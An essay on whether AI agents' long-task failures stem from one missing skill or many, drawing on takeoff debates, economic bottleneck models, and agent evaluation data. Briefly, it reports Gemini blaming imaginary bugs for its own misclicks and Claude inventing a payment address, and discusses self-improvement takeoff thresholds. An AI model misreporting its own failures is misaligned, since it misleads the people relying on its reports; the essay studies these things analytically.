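- **Adversaries.** A scientist's assistant faces nobody who wants it to fail. An agent open to the web, or one in military use, does.
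- **Physical work.** Some materials research suits existing robots. Other laboratory work involves building a part, finding that it does not quite fit, and building another.

Toner thinks these curves are probably rising too, and that AI could remain uneven and still eventually surpass people at most or all things. Her claim is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

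Each of her reasons calls for a different remedy: better scoring, access to records and people, resistance to attack, and capable hands. One missing ability probably doesn't explain them all. A believer in the strong claim could answer that an agent able to learn on the job would master the grant portals and need fewer scored attempts at everything. That would deal with checking and context, but hardly with adversaries or hands.

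The failures she describes also suggest that several weaknesses hold agents back. In one experiment, several AI models competed to sell merchandise online. Gemini, Google's model, attributed its problems to technical bugs, including a publish button that didn't respond. All but one of the bugs were imaginary. Gemini had clicked in the wrong place without detecting the mistake. Inaccurate clicking blocked the sale, and a second weakness, poor diagnosis, kept the agent from finding a way round. In another experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15, sometimes gave customers an invented payment address, and sold metal goods at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. Fixing any one of these faults would still have left the shop badly run. Both cases are anecdotes about models from 2025, but the second looks much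 more like several weaknesses than one.

### From one task to all of them

The argument that AI lacks one general ability often starts from a feeling that something is missing. In August 2025 Steve Newman, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that current systems are not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, but that he could not say why. His candidates for what was missing were memory, continuous learning (picking up skills while working), judgement and insight. He called them all debatable and suspected that some of these words cover many separate abilities. He was sure only that something is missing, because AI still can't do a lot of things.

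A system missing many things would also produce a long list of failures. Newman himself left open whether the gap would close through a recognisable breakthrough or through slow progress in which nobody could afterwards point to the decisive insight. He compared AI with the films at the computer graphics conferences he attended in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films looked real to him until he saw better shadows or hair in the next year's. On that view, people see what a system lacked only after a better one arrives.

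The product rule makes the strong claim precise enough to test. Suppose that every long task calls once on the same missing skill, which succeeds with probability g, and that the agent gets through the rest of task i with probability rᵢ. Its chance of finishing is then

Pᵢ = g × rᵢ

In three hypothetical tasks that depend on the same weak skill, an agent would get through everything else 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. If g, its success rate on that skill, is 5%, it finishes the tasks 4.5%, 3.5% and 2.5% of the time. If g rises to 95%, it finishes them 85.5%, 66.5% and 47.5% of the time, a 19-fold increase for each. If each task had its own weak skill, improving one skill would help only one task.

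A general fall in error rates would also raise success on all three tasks, but by different factors. Halving a constant hazard rate would raise success 4.7-fold on the task with a 4.5% success rate and 6.3-fold on the one with 2.5%. OpenAI's estimates for its own agents also show unequal gains, with success doubling on the shorter research tasks and growing 2.7-fold on the longer ones. Gaining one skill needed once per task would have multiplied both success rates by the same factor. This evidence is thin, since longer tasks may require the skill more often, but it does not support the simplest version of the strong claim.

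One missing skill need not mean one gating step, because an agent may need that skill at every step. Agent A, whose 20 steps are all equally risky, might lack only one thing, such as the habit of checking its work. If acquiring that habit raised its success rate on each step from 90% to 99.5%, its completion rate would rise from 12% to 90%, although no step was ever harder than the rest. The ability to recover from errors is another such skill, as Wang and colleagues' model of contaminated runs illustrates. Someone who believes that an agent lacks one general skill can therefore accept that risk is spread evenly across its steps.

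### A missing gear or a secret sauce

Writers on AI risk were debating the idea of a missing last part well before useful agents existed. They were arguing about whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable, would be sudden. *Missing gear for intelligence*, an entry in a wiki on these debates, describes an argument in which the final addition is small but the rest of the system depends on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, supplied the gear analogy, in which removing a few gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%.

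In the *secret sauce* argument (see *Secret sauce for intelligence*), the final addition is a large breakthrough. Its proponents think that intelligence is fundamentally simple and that progress towards it comes in a few large steps. A research team could find a missing gear while making routine adjustments, but a secret sauce requires a discovery, though not necessarily by a person. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, and training a neural network is also a search, so it might find the secret sauce before anyone understands it.

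Only the missing gear resembles a single step that blocks an otherwise capable system, because it assumes that the other parts are already in place. A secret sauce might improve every ability at once or replace the old method altogether, so the earlier system could have been weak throughout.

Both arguments rely on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises it by noting that the two have similar brains and very different powers, and that the change took little evolutionary time. The comparison doesn't show whether a missing gear or a secret sauce caused the difference. Yudkowsky has also pointed out that its use is limited because evolution could not have built a brain around a missing gear, since every ancestor had to function without it. Anyone who thinks a few final changes produced the leap has to say what they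 were. He suggested the brain's ability to model or control itself as one candidate.

The writer Wei Dai argued that the brain of the physicist and mathematician John von Neumann must have had much the same architecture as an ordinary professor's, so a comparable gain in AI might take only a few design changes. This is a fair reason to think that small changes can have large effects, but not that present systems are one change short, because the ordinary professor already has a complete and working mind.

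*Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* proposes another candidate for the missing skill: the ability to learn how to learn well. Small initial differences in that ability would grow enormous over time. But gains could compound this way even in a system with no single step blocking it.

The economist Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in an earlier round of this debate, replied that most innovation consists of small improvements. Even if there is a secret sauce, finding it might not cause a sudden jump. Researchers may already have it, or they may find it before they have enough computing power to run it cheaply, in which case its effects would appear gradually as hardware improved.

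### Payoff thresholds

A sudden gain can come from steady improvement rather than from any special part. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written in about 2018, gives the example of boats. As boats steadily improve, they may at some point be able to carry sailors to the next island, and their value then jumps although their design has changed only a little. This is the idea of a *payoff threshold*.

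Reaching the island is a yes-or-no result, like completing a task end to end. A boat can start reaching it even if no single component was holding it back, because the hull, sail and stores may each have improved a little. An agent can likewise start completing a task whose steps are all about equally hard by improving a little at each one.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and likely course of technology, rates this argument as weak. It measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain, and had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. It explains why they are rare with an example. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose guns reached 100 metres per second would then try to reach 500, even if the new gun cost nearly a hundred times as much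 to make. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, with no leap in value for money.

In that story the speed of the guns still jumps. AI Impacts concedes this, since its argument is about the results people care about and not the technical measure. For agents, heavy investment in a blocking step could produce a sudden rise in end-to-end success that at first costs nearly as much as employing a person and becomes cheap later. Mollick and AI Impacts both expect effort to go toward the obstacle. Mollick infers that AI's abilities will improve in jumps, while AI Impacts infers that AI's value will grow smoothly, and both can be true.

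### Whether a crowded field would have found it

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used similar reasoning to build a fuller case for gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version, because it is easier to make. He and Yudkowsky debated the point at length in writing in 2021. By then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had taken over the gradualist side from Hanson.

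Christiano replied to the idea of a missing last part by arguing that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. He thought that the more people have searched a field, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take many improvements. He also thought that large rewards attract searchers, though he considered this pattern slightly less reliable. He therefore expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually, becoming more useful as investment grew.

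Yudkowsky argued that an AI with 19 of a later system's 20 critical insights need not have 95% of its ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained few new ideas but still broke the trend in Go. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with all but one of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. He also doubted that money guarantees a thorough search for such insights, because groups of core researchers often stop scaling well at about fifty people.

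His arithmetic about the 19 insights is sound, and Agent B, with its 19 good steps and one bad one, illustrates it. But it shows only that such cases are possible, while Christiano's argument is about how often they occur. Christiano could also explain some of the examples. He thought it was easier to improve quickly on problems that had attracted little money, and he expected the record in Go to make sense after accounting for the move from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind. Bitcoin also came out of a small field.

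Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about chimpanzees for a related reason. Christiano thought usefulness jumped between chimpanzees and humans because evolution, unlike engineers, was not selecting for it. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still shows that a modest change to a brain can bring many new abilities at once, and that a different selection process doesn't prove that progress will be smooth.

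The argument from crowded fields assumes that investors know what the gating step is, because they cannot otherwise direct money at it. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the exchanges, remarked that even a perfectly efficient market can be surprised by undiscovered physics. AI companies knew that their slides looked dull and that their models were weak at mathematics, so Christiano's reasoning applies well to the modest claim, but less well to a general ability that, if Newman is right, nobody can name.

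### Sudden progress without a gating step

Much of this dispute concerns causes of rapid progress that do not require a blocked step.

| Proposed cause | What changes | Is there a gating step? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gear | One small part lets the existing parts work together | Yes, if tasks need the part at one point; no, if they need it throughout |
| Secret sauce | A new method improves many abilities at once | Not necessarily |
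| Payoff threshold | Gradual gains carry a system over a yes-or-no line | Only if one part determines when it crosses |
| Self-improvement | AI speeds up the research that improves AI | No |
| Burst of spending | A company puts far more effort into a neglected problem | No, though the money may go to one |

Self-improvement is the easiest to confuse with a missing skill, because it also has a threshold. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 times it keeps growing. Nothing in the first pile is defective. An AI company could cross a similar threshold as every step in its research became slightly more reliable.

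Part of the exchange does concern a gating step. Christiano thought that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be improving its output only modestly, so their departure will not remove a sharp bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly described how cars replaced horses, or how programs replaced people at Go.

For a gated task, each is right about a different quantity. Suppose a person does Agent B's bad step without fail and the agent does the other 19. Together they finish about 91% of the time, compared with 12% for the agent alone. If the agent then learns to do the bad step 99.5% of the time, its success rate working alone jumps to 90%, but the output of the whole process hardly changes. AI Impacts argues more generally that new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them, so much of its value comes early.

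An agent that has to wait for a person can work no faster than the person answers. For this reason, Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* warns that automating "almost everything" could be very different from automating everything. Economists such as Jones and Tonetti build the same constraint into their weak-link models of growth.

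## The view that each removed bottleneck exposes another

Economists who study automation give a reason to expect slow progress overall even when single steps fall quickly. Whatever machines cannot yet do limits the output of the whole, and once machines take over that part, the next-slowest part sets the limit. Mollick watches for the burst of new uses after a bottleneck goes, whereas these economists ask how much of the gain the next bottleneck absorbs. (They usually call the parts of a job its "tasks", which correspond to the steps of a longer task.)

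### How a twentieth of the work caps the speed-up

Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and an AI system takes over 95 of them, doing that work instantly and at no cost. The person still needs 5 hours for the rest, so the project goes 20 times faster. No further improvement in the AI's share of the work can raise that figure. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

where s is the share of the original working time that a person still has to put in, and m is how many times faster the machine does everything else. As m grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

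Suppose the last 5 hours of human work in a 100-hour project consist of 3 hours of checking and 2 hours of negotiating with a supplier. If AI takes over the checking, the maximum speedup rises from 20 times to 50 times. If it then takes over the negotiating, the cap disappears and the project runs as fast as the AI can work.

| Machine's speed relative to a person | Speed-up while a person does 5% | Speed-up once the machine does everything |
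|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 10 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 1,000 |

The jump at the end is therefore modest if the machine is ten times as fast as a person, and enormous if it is a thousand times as fast. Between the second and third rows, the machine becomes ten times faster at the easy work, but the project speeds up by only about a sixth while a person remains involved. Progress on the easy steps has little effect at the time, but it determines how much the project speeds up once the machine can also do the last step.

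### Jobs in which quality multiplies

Amdahl's law assumes that the person does the remaining steps exactly as before. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, let the person do them better. They build on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a job of n steps, output is the product of the quality of each step:

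Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The formula has the same shape as the product rule for an agent's chance of finishing, with quality in place of probability. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the rest of the model. A worker has h hours to divide among the steps, and the quality of a step is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. Dividing the time evenly is best, and it gives every step a quality of ah/n. If the firm rents machines that do k of the steps at quality θ, the worker can spread all h hours over the other n − k, and output becomes

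Y = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In a job of 20 steps, automating one step raises output if the machine does it more than 38% as well as the worker did, because the worker has more time for the other 19. If ten steps are automated, the machines need to be only half as good as the worker was. Partial automation can also raise pay, since it increases the value of the steps the worker still does.

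The same mechanism makes the last step hard to automate. By then the worker spends the whole day on it and reaches a quality of ah, which in a 20-step job is 20 times the original quality. A machine has to beat that to raise output. The factor of 20 assumes that quality grows in proportion to hours, which can't be true of every step. Spending all day approving a timesheet, for example, doesn't make the approval 20 times better. But people probably do get better at the one step they have left, which raises the standard a machine has to meet.

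In an example from a post by aleximas, automating one step of a job costs a firm $10 million. If 19 other steps still need a person, the firm keeps paying the worker, but if the step is the last one, it saves the whole wage. Firms should therefore try hardest to automate the final step, and jobs with few steps, such as long-haul trucking, should be at greater risk than jobs with many, such as consulting. A commenter on the post inferred that multi-step jobs would be automated extremely abruptly, with white-collar workers becoming more and more valuable and then suddenly losing that value.

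Gans is less definite in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that when AI does 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans thinks the remaining tenth may become a better job, or there may be less work and fewer people doing it, depending largely on how the steps fit together and how much more customers buy. He adds that pay is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the firm could replace the worker even while the worker's contribution is growing.

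Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles, even if the machines improve smoothly. A two-step job with invented prices shows why. The job's output is the quality of one step multiplied by the quality of the other. A worker who does both steps does each at quality 1, and a worker who does only one does it at quality 2. A machine does a step at quality θ and rents for 7.5, in the same units as output. Net of rent, the firm gets 1 with no machines, 2θ − 7.5 with one, and θ² − 15 with two. When θ is 3.9, these options are worth 1, 0.3 and 0.2, so the firm rents nothing. When θ is 4.1, they are worth 1, 0.7 and 1.8, so the firm automates both steps at once.

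Sudden adoption is weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability. The machines could already do both steps, and this firm replaced its whole process in a month because a 5% improvement made them worth renting.

### Chains of steps with one check at the end

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result from the cost of checking. In its model, a firm must complete every step of a fixed sequence to produce one unit of output, so total output equals the number of times the firm completes its least-completed step. Economists call this a Leontief technology. A person can do each step by hand, use AI and check the result, or leave the step to AI without a check.

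The third option is available only inside a *chain*, a run of adjacent steps in which the AI's output from each step feeds the next and a person checks only the final output. For example, a data scientist might ask an AI to fetch the data, build the analysis and draft the report, and then read only the report. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds, which is the product of the steps' success rates.

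A simplified costing with invented numbers shows what follows for a gating step. Let v be the time a person needs to request and check a chain's output. If the person reruns a failed chain until it passes, the expected cost in working time is

v / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person 60 minutes, and v is 30 minutes. The AI succeeds 98% of the time on nine of the steps, but only with probability g on the sixth. While g is low, the fastest arrangement is for the AI to do the first five steps in one chain, a person to do the sixth, and the AI to do the last four in another chain, which takes about 126 minutes. Having the AI do all ten steps in one chain takes about 36/g minutes, which is faster once g passes 29%.

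When g is below 29%, better AI on the sixth step saves no time. Just above 29%, each extra percentage point saves more than four minutes, but by 90% it saves less than half a minute. The worker's part also changes abruptly at 29%, from three separate pieces of work to one. On its own, the sixth step would not be worth giving to AI until g passed 50%, but it is worth including in a chain with its neighbouring steps once g passes 29%. If the hard step came first or last, doing it by hand would leave one chain instead of two, and the job would take 96 minutes instead of 126.

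In a February version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues reported, more generally, that better AI brings non-linear productivity gains. In the October version they call the returns "non-monotone" and compare them to the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings little measurable benefit until firms reorganise around it. As AI improves, costs fall smoothly for any fixed arrangement of the work, and the sudden changes come from the firm switching arrangements.

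Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in data on actual work. They combined people's ratings of which activities AI could speed up, records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for, and the order of the steps in each workflow. They took that order from practitioners' documentation for business processes and had a language model generate it for whole occupations. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance, and people were more likely to give AI a given kind of step when AI also did the steps next to it. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI for fewer of those steps when they were scattered.

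These results support the idea that neighbouring steps matter. But they come from comparing workflows rather than following a firm as its AI improves, so the abrupt reorganisation remains a prediction. The simplified cost calculation also assumes that the person catches every error and that reruns are independent, but an agent's reruns often aren't independent.

### Weak links in a whole economy

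Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the argument to economic growth. In its simplest form, their production formula is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of step i and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one step's output makes up for less of another's. They set σ below 1, which makes every step essential. If machines produced an infinite amount of everything except step j, total output would equal Yⱼ.

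How tight the limit is depends on σ. If all steps are equally important, workers can move freely to the ones machines can't do, and machines supply the rest without limit, the formula gives a cap of

(1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

times the original output, where s is the share of steps still done by people. With s at 5%, the cap is 20 if σ is zero, which is the case in Amdahl's law. It is about 54 if σ is a quarter and 400 if σ is a half. The 20-fold cap is thus the strictest version, in which a firm can't economise at all on the scarce step. For any σ below 1, the cap is finite until s reaches zero.

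Firms in this model automate a step when machines become the cheaper way to do it. At that point machines and workers cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machine productivity in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. They also estimate that if private businesses had automated no more steps after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving the machines on already automated steps would have raised output little, because the other steps would have held it back.

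When Jones and Tonetti project their model forward, growth speeds up slowly for at least 50 years. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, the model produces infinite income around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The infinity is a feature of the mathematics, and they call the simulations inherently speculative. Their historical data are also uncertain because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which steps were automated in each year. They call this measurement "heroic" and the numbers preliminary.

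### A slower task or a stopped one

These models assume that a person does any step the AI can't, so a gating step slows output. Without that person, the task stops. An AI that handles 95% of a project might make a firm nearly 20 times as productive, but it would score zero on a test that required it to finish the whole project alone.

When an AI becomes able to do the last step, end-to-end success can jump, as Agent B's did, but the firm's gain depends on the machine's speed. If the machine is ten times as fast as a person, automating the last step raises the speed-up only from 6.9 to 10. The economists' models therefore predict slow change while any step still needs a person. Once no step does, they allow a jump but don't guarantee one, because the AI may learn the last step slowly.

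Removing the person can also expose a weakness that the person was covering. In the ten-step job, the worker who does the sixth step by hand has to look at the first chain's output and can catch its errors. In a single chain of ten steps, nobody looks until the end, so the same first five steps have to be more reliable. Because a person still checks the end of every chain, even the fully chained job does not count as end-to-end success, and that check is the next bottleneck.

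*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, gives another reason for the gains to come late. Doing one step often makes a worker better at related ones, so workers keep doing some steps that machines could do in order to stay good at the ones machines can't. Automating the first few steps of such a cluster has little or no effect on output, and automating the rest has more, even if none of the remaining steps is unusually hard.

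A firm can also redesign the whole job instead of removing bottlenecks one at a time. The highly automated "dark warehouses" that aleximas describes run around the clock with very few people. They were built for machines from the start, so their designers did not need to find a robot for every step in a human picker's day. A list of the steps people now do can therefore be a misleading guide to which one will be automated last.

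The economists' argument is stronger for a research programme or an economy than for a single task. A well-defined task has a finite list of steps, and an agent may already do all but one. An economy has so many steps that one bottleneck can follow another for decades, as in Jones and Tonetti's projections.

### What happened to software

This view can be tested in software development, because developers took up AI early and their work leaves a record at each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, working paper, May 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's internal data on the use of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned job.

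The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Using the previous year avoids a control group full of undetected AI users. The study also ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI, as a placebo test, and found no difference in trends between the two groups before adoption.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
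|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the decline to people: someone has to review the code, fit it into a project and decide to release it, and AI had not speeded up those stages as much. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous one with human or AI effort, and they estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. If the output of one stage grew without limit and effort at the next stayed fixed, the next stage's output would grow by a factor of at most

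(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

where θ is the percentage rise in a stage's output for each 1% rise in what the previous stage supplies. With σ at 0.25, the factor is 1.26 if θ is 0.5, and 2.15 if θ is 0.9. Even an infinite supply of code would barely double the next stage's output.

The decline is clear, but human bottlenecks may not explain all of it. It is steepest between lines of code and files, both of which agents already produce themselves. Agents may be writing more code for the same purpose. The estimate of 0.25 comes from the pattern of decline, so it is not separate evidence of the cause. The data also exclude most software that companies build for internal use.

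In four large app stores, the number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users had trouble finding them. If the apps were good, the bottleneck had moved from the developers' work to users' attention.

People stayed involved in the later stages throughout, so the study measures how much those stages slowed output but can't show what agents would have released alone.

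### How often people stepped in at OpenAI

In a report of 6 September 2026, OpenAI examined the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

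On tasks of that length, the end-to-end success rate was less than half the rate that includes human help. Interventions became more necessary as tasks became more complex. The figure doesn't show why people stepped in. Some may have helped an agent past a step it could not do, while others may have corrected small mistakes or changed their minds about what they wanted. Some of those tasks might also have succeeded without help.

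The same report describes bottlenecks moving. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at fixing problems with internal research systems. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for such problems, and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 standard working days of work for every working day of human labour in the research organisation, but very little of their output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

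OpenAI expects the steps that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important limits on progress. It also expects the supply of computing power to matter more as other limits ease, and agents can't remove that limit just by learning a step. For both reasons, it cautions that research as a whole probably won't speed up as fast as the measures of agent use suggest.

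## Where agents' runs actually stop

METR's time-horizon data record whether a run passed but not when it went wrong, so they can't directly show whether failures are spread along a task or concentrated at one step. The first attempts to find out relied on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's half-life model:

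p(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

T is still the 50% horizon. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task gets longer, and when k is above 1 it rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out.

Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model he tested. He estimates k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people in METR's data. The table shows how k affects three workers with the same 50% horizon.

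| Task length | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical AI model) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A low k therefore helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its k. OpenAI's October estimates for its own agents give a k of about 0.43, if the tasks in its longer group are twice as long as those in its shorter group.

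In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because k came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. An unusually low k would have explained the difference, but the model's k was much like the others'.

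The new curve is not clearly the right one, because METR's usual curve, the log-logistic, fits about equally well. Each curve fit better for seven AI models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the two also predicted tasks held out of the fit about equally well, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best.

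The two curves nearly match for success rates between 20% and 80% but diverge outside that range. According to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 37 seconds, so the log-logistic curve would give about 12 minutes. Hamilton's post gives gaps of ten and a hundred times but labels both 99.9%, so the size of the gap at each success rate is unclear. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

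Adding more long tasks would not resolve this, because the 99% horizon depends on how often agents fail very easy ones. To test how much those failures matter, METR changed its data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at high reliability would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

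### Why the curve can't locate the failures

Hamilton interprets the falling failure rate as a sign that an agent or person who gets through the start of a task has probably understood it and is less likely to fail later. But the same pattern appears if the failure rate is constant within each task and differs between tasks.

Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent and have a hazard rate of 0.05 per hour, while the other half contain something it can barely do and have a rate of 2 per hour. Its overall success rate is 54% at one hour, 46% at two and 41% at four. A constant hazard rate that gave 54% at one hour would give 30% at two and 9% at four. A single curve fitted to all the tasks would show a hazard rate that starts at about 1 per hour and drops to 0.05 by the fourth hour, although neither group's rate changes.

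The overall rate drops because the mix of remaining tasks changes. The agent soon fails most of the blocked tasks, so nearly all the tasks it can still pass at longer lengths are of the kind that suits it. If each task's hazard rate is constant, the overall rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the hazard rates among the tasks the agent has not yet failed, so it falls whenever those rates differ.

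Conversely, impossible steps scattered at random across tasks produce a constant hazard rate per step. Runs can therefore have a k of 1 with gating steps, or a k of 0.6 without them.

METR's tasks vary greatly in difficulty at any given length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, separates two meanings of an 80% horizon. One is the length at which a model passes 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The other is the length at which it passes 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task, which is shorter because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. For the last model analyzed, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the two horizons were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes. In the comments, someone from METR doubted the lower figure and gave METR's own as 42 minutes, but agreed that METR's method pools all tasks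 of a given length without estimating how hard each one is. Hamilton also warns that the data can't separate a task's length from its difficulty.

### Running the same task many times

A more direct test is to run an agent on the same task repeatedly. If a single hard step is the obstacle, it should stop the agent nearly every time. METR's results for GPT-5 showed a split between tasks it always passed and tasks it always failed.

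Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found an even stronger split. They ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that decide whether a fix works. The agent, which used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, fixed 77 of the bugs in all eight runs and 28 in none. It succeeded between two and six times on only 21. If its chance of success on every task had equaled its overall rate of 68%, it would have passed all eight runs on about 7 tasks and failed all eight on practically none. A weaker agent, with an overall rate of 34%, passed 14 tasks every time and failed 65 every time.

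METR typically gives each model eight attempts at a task, and it has published success rates for six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always pass. Opus 4.5 never passed three of them, passed two a quarter of the time, and passed the remaining task half of the time. Its successor, Opus 4.6, never passed one task and passed the other five between 83% and 100% of the time, so it had no middling rates. The sample is small, and the tasks were picked because Opus 4.5 had trouble with them.

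The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published success rates for long tasks. It tests models on self-contained hacking problems, six of which would take an expert more than eight hours. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gives results for these six with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time too when AISI removed the limit.

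An agent that passes an eight-hour task on every attempt must have a very low risk of failure throughout it, so these results are hard to reconcile with a half-life measured in hours. However, they don't identify a gating step. The sixth task needed a larger budget, which limits the whole run rather than any one part. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks, and the newer Mythos Preview succeeded on 6 of 10 attempts at its 32-step simulated network attack, so intermediate success rates do occur on more complex work.

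Success rates near zero and one are weaker evidence for gating steps than they seem. An agent that fails a task eight times out of eight could still have a success rate of up to about 31%, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, an agent can fail a task almost every time even if no single step is especially hard. If it passes each of 20 equally hard steps 75% of the time, it finishes the task 0.3% of the time, and at 99.9% per step it finishes 98% of the time. A set of tasks that differ in this way will also produce mostly success rates near zero and one. The repeated runs are therefore strong evidence that risk is uneven across tasks, but researchers have to examine the failed runs to learn how risk is spread within a task.

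### The search for the decisive error

Many studies from 2025 and 2026 try to find where an agent's run went wrong, which they call *failure attribution*. They work from records of the agent's actions and usually count each action as a step, so "action" is the better word here.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives the usual definition of a decisive error as an action that, if replaced with a correct one, would have turned failure into success, provided the rest of the run also unfolded correctly. The earliest such action is where the failure began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) similarly describes runs that may contain hundreds of actions but fail because of one early decision.

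Under this definition, finding a decisive error isn't evidence of a gating step. Agent A, with 20 equally risky steps, fails at whichever one goes wrong first, and that failure is the run's decisive error. We could identify a gating step only if separate runs of the same task failed at the same step.

Failed runs often go wrong early. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands. The runs came from seven models, mostly from 2025, in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and made the final decisions. In half of the runs, the decisive error came by action 7. Runs were typically beyond rescue by about action 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about action 16.

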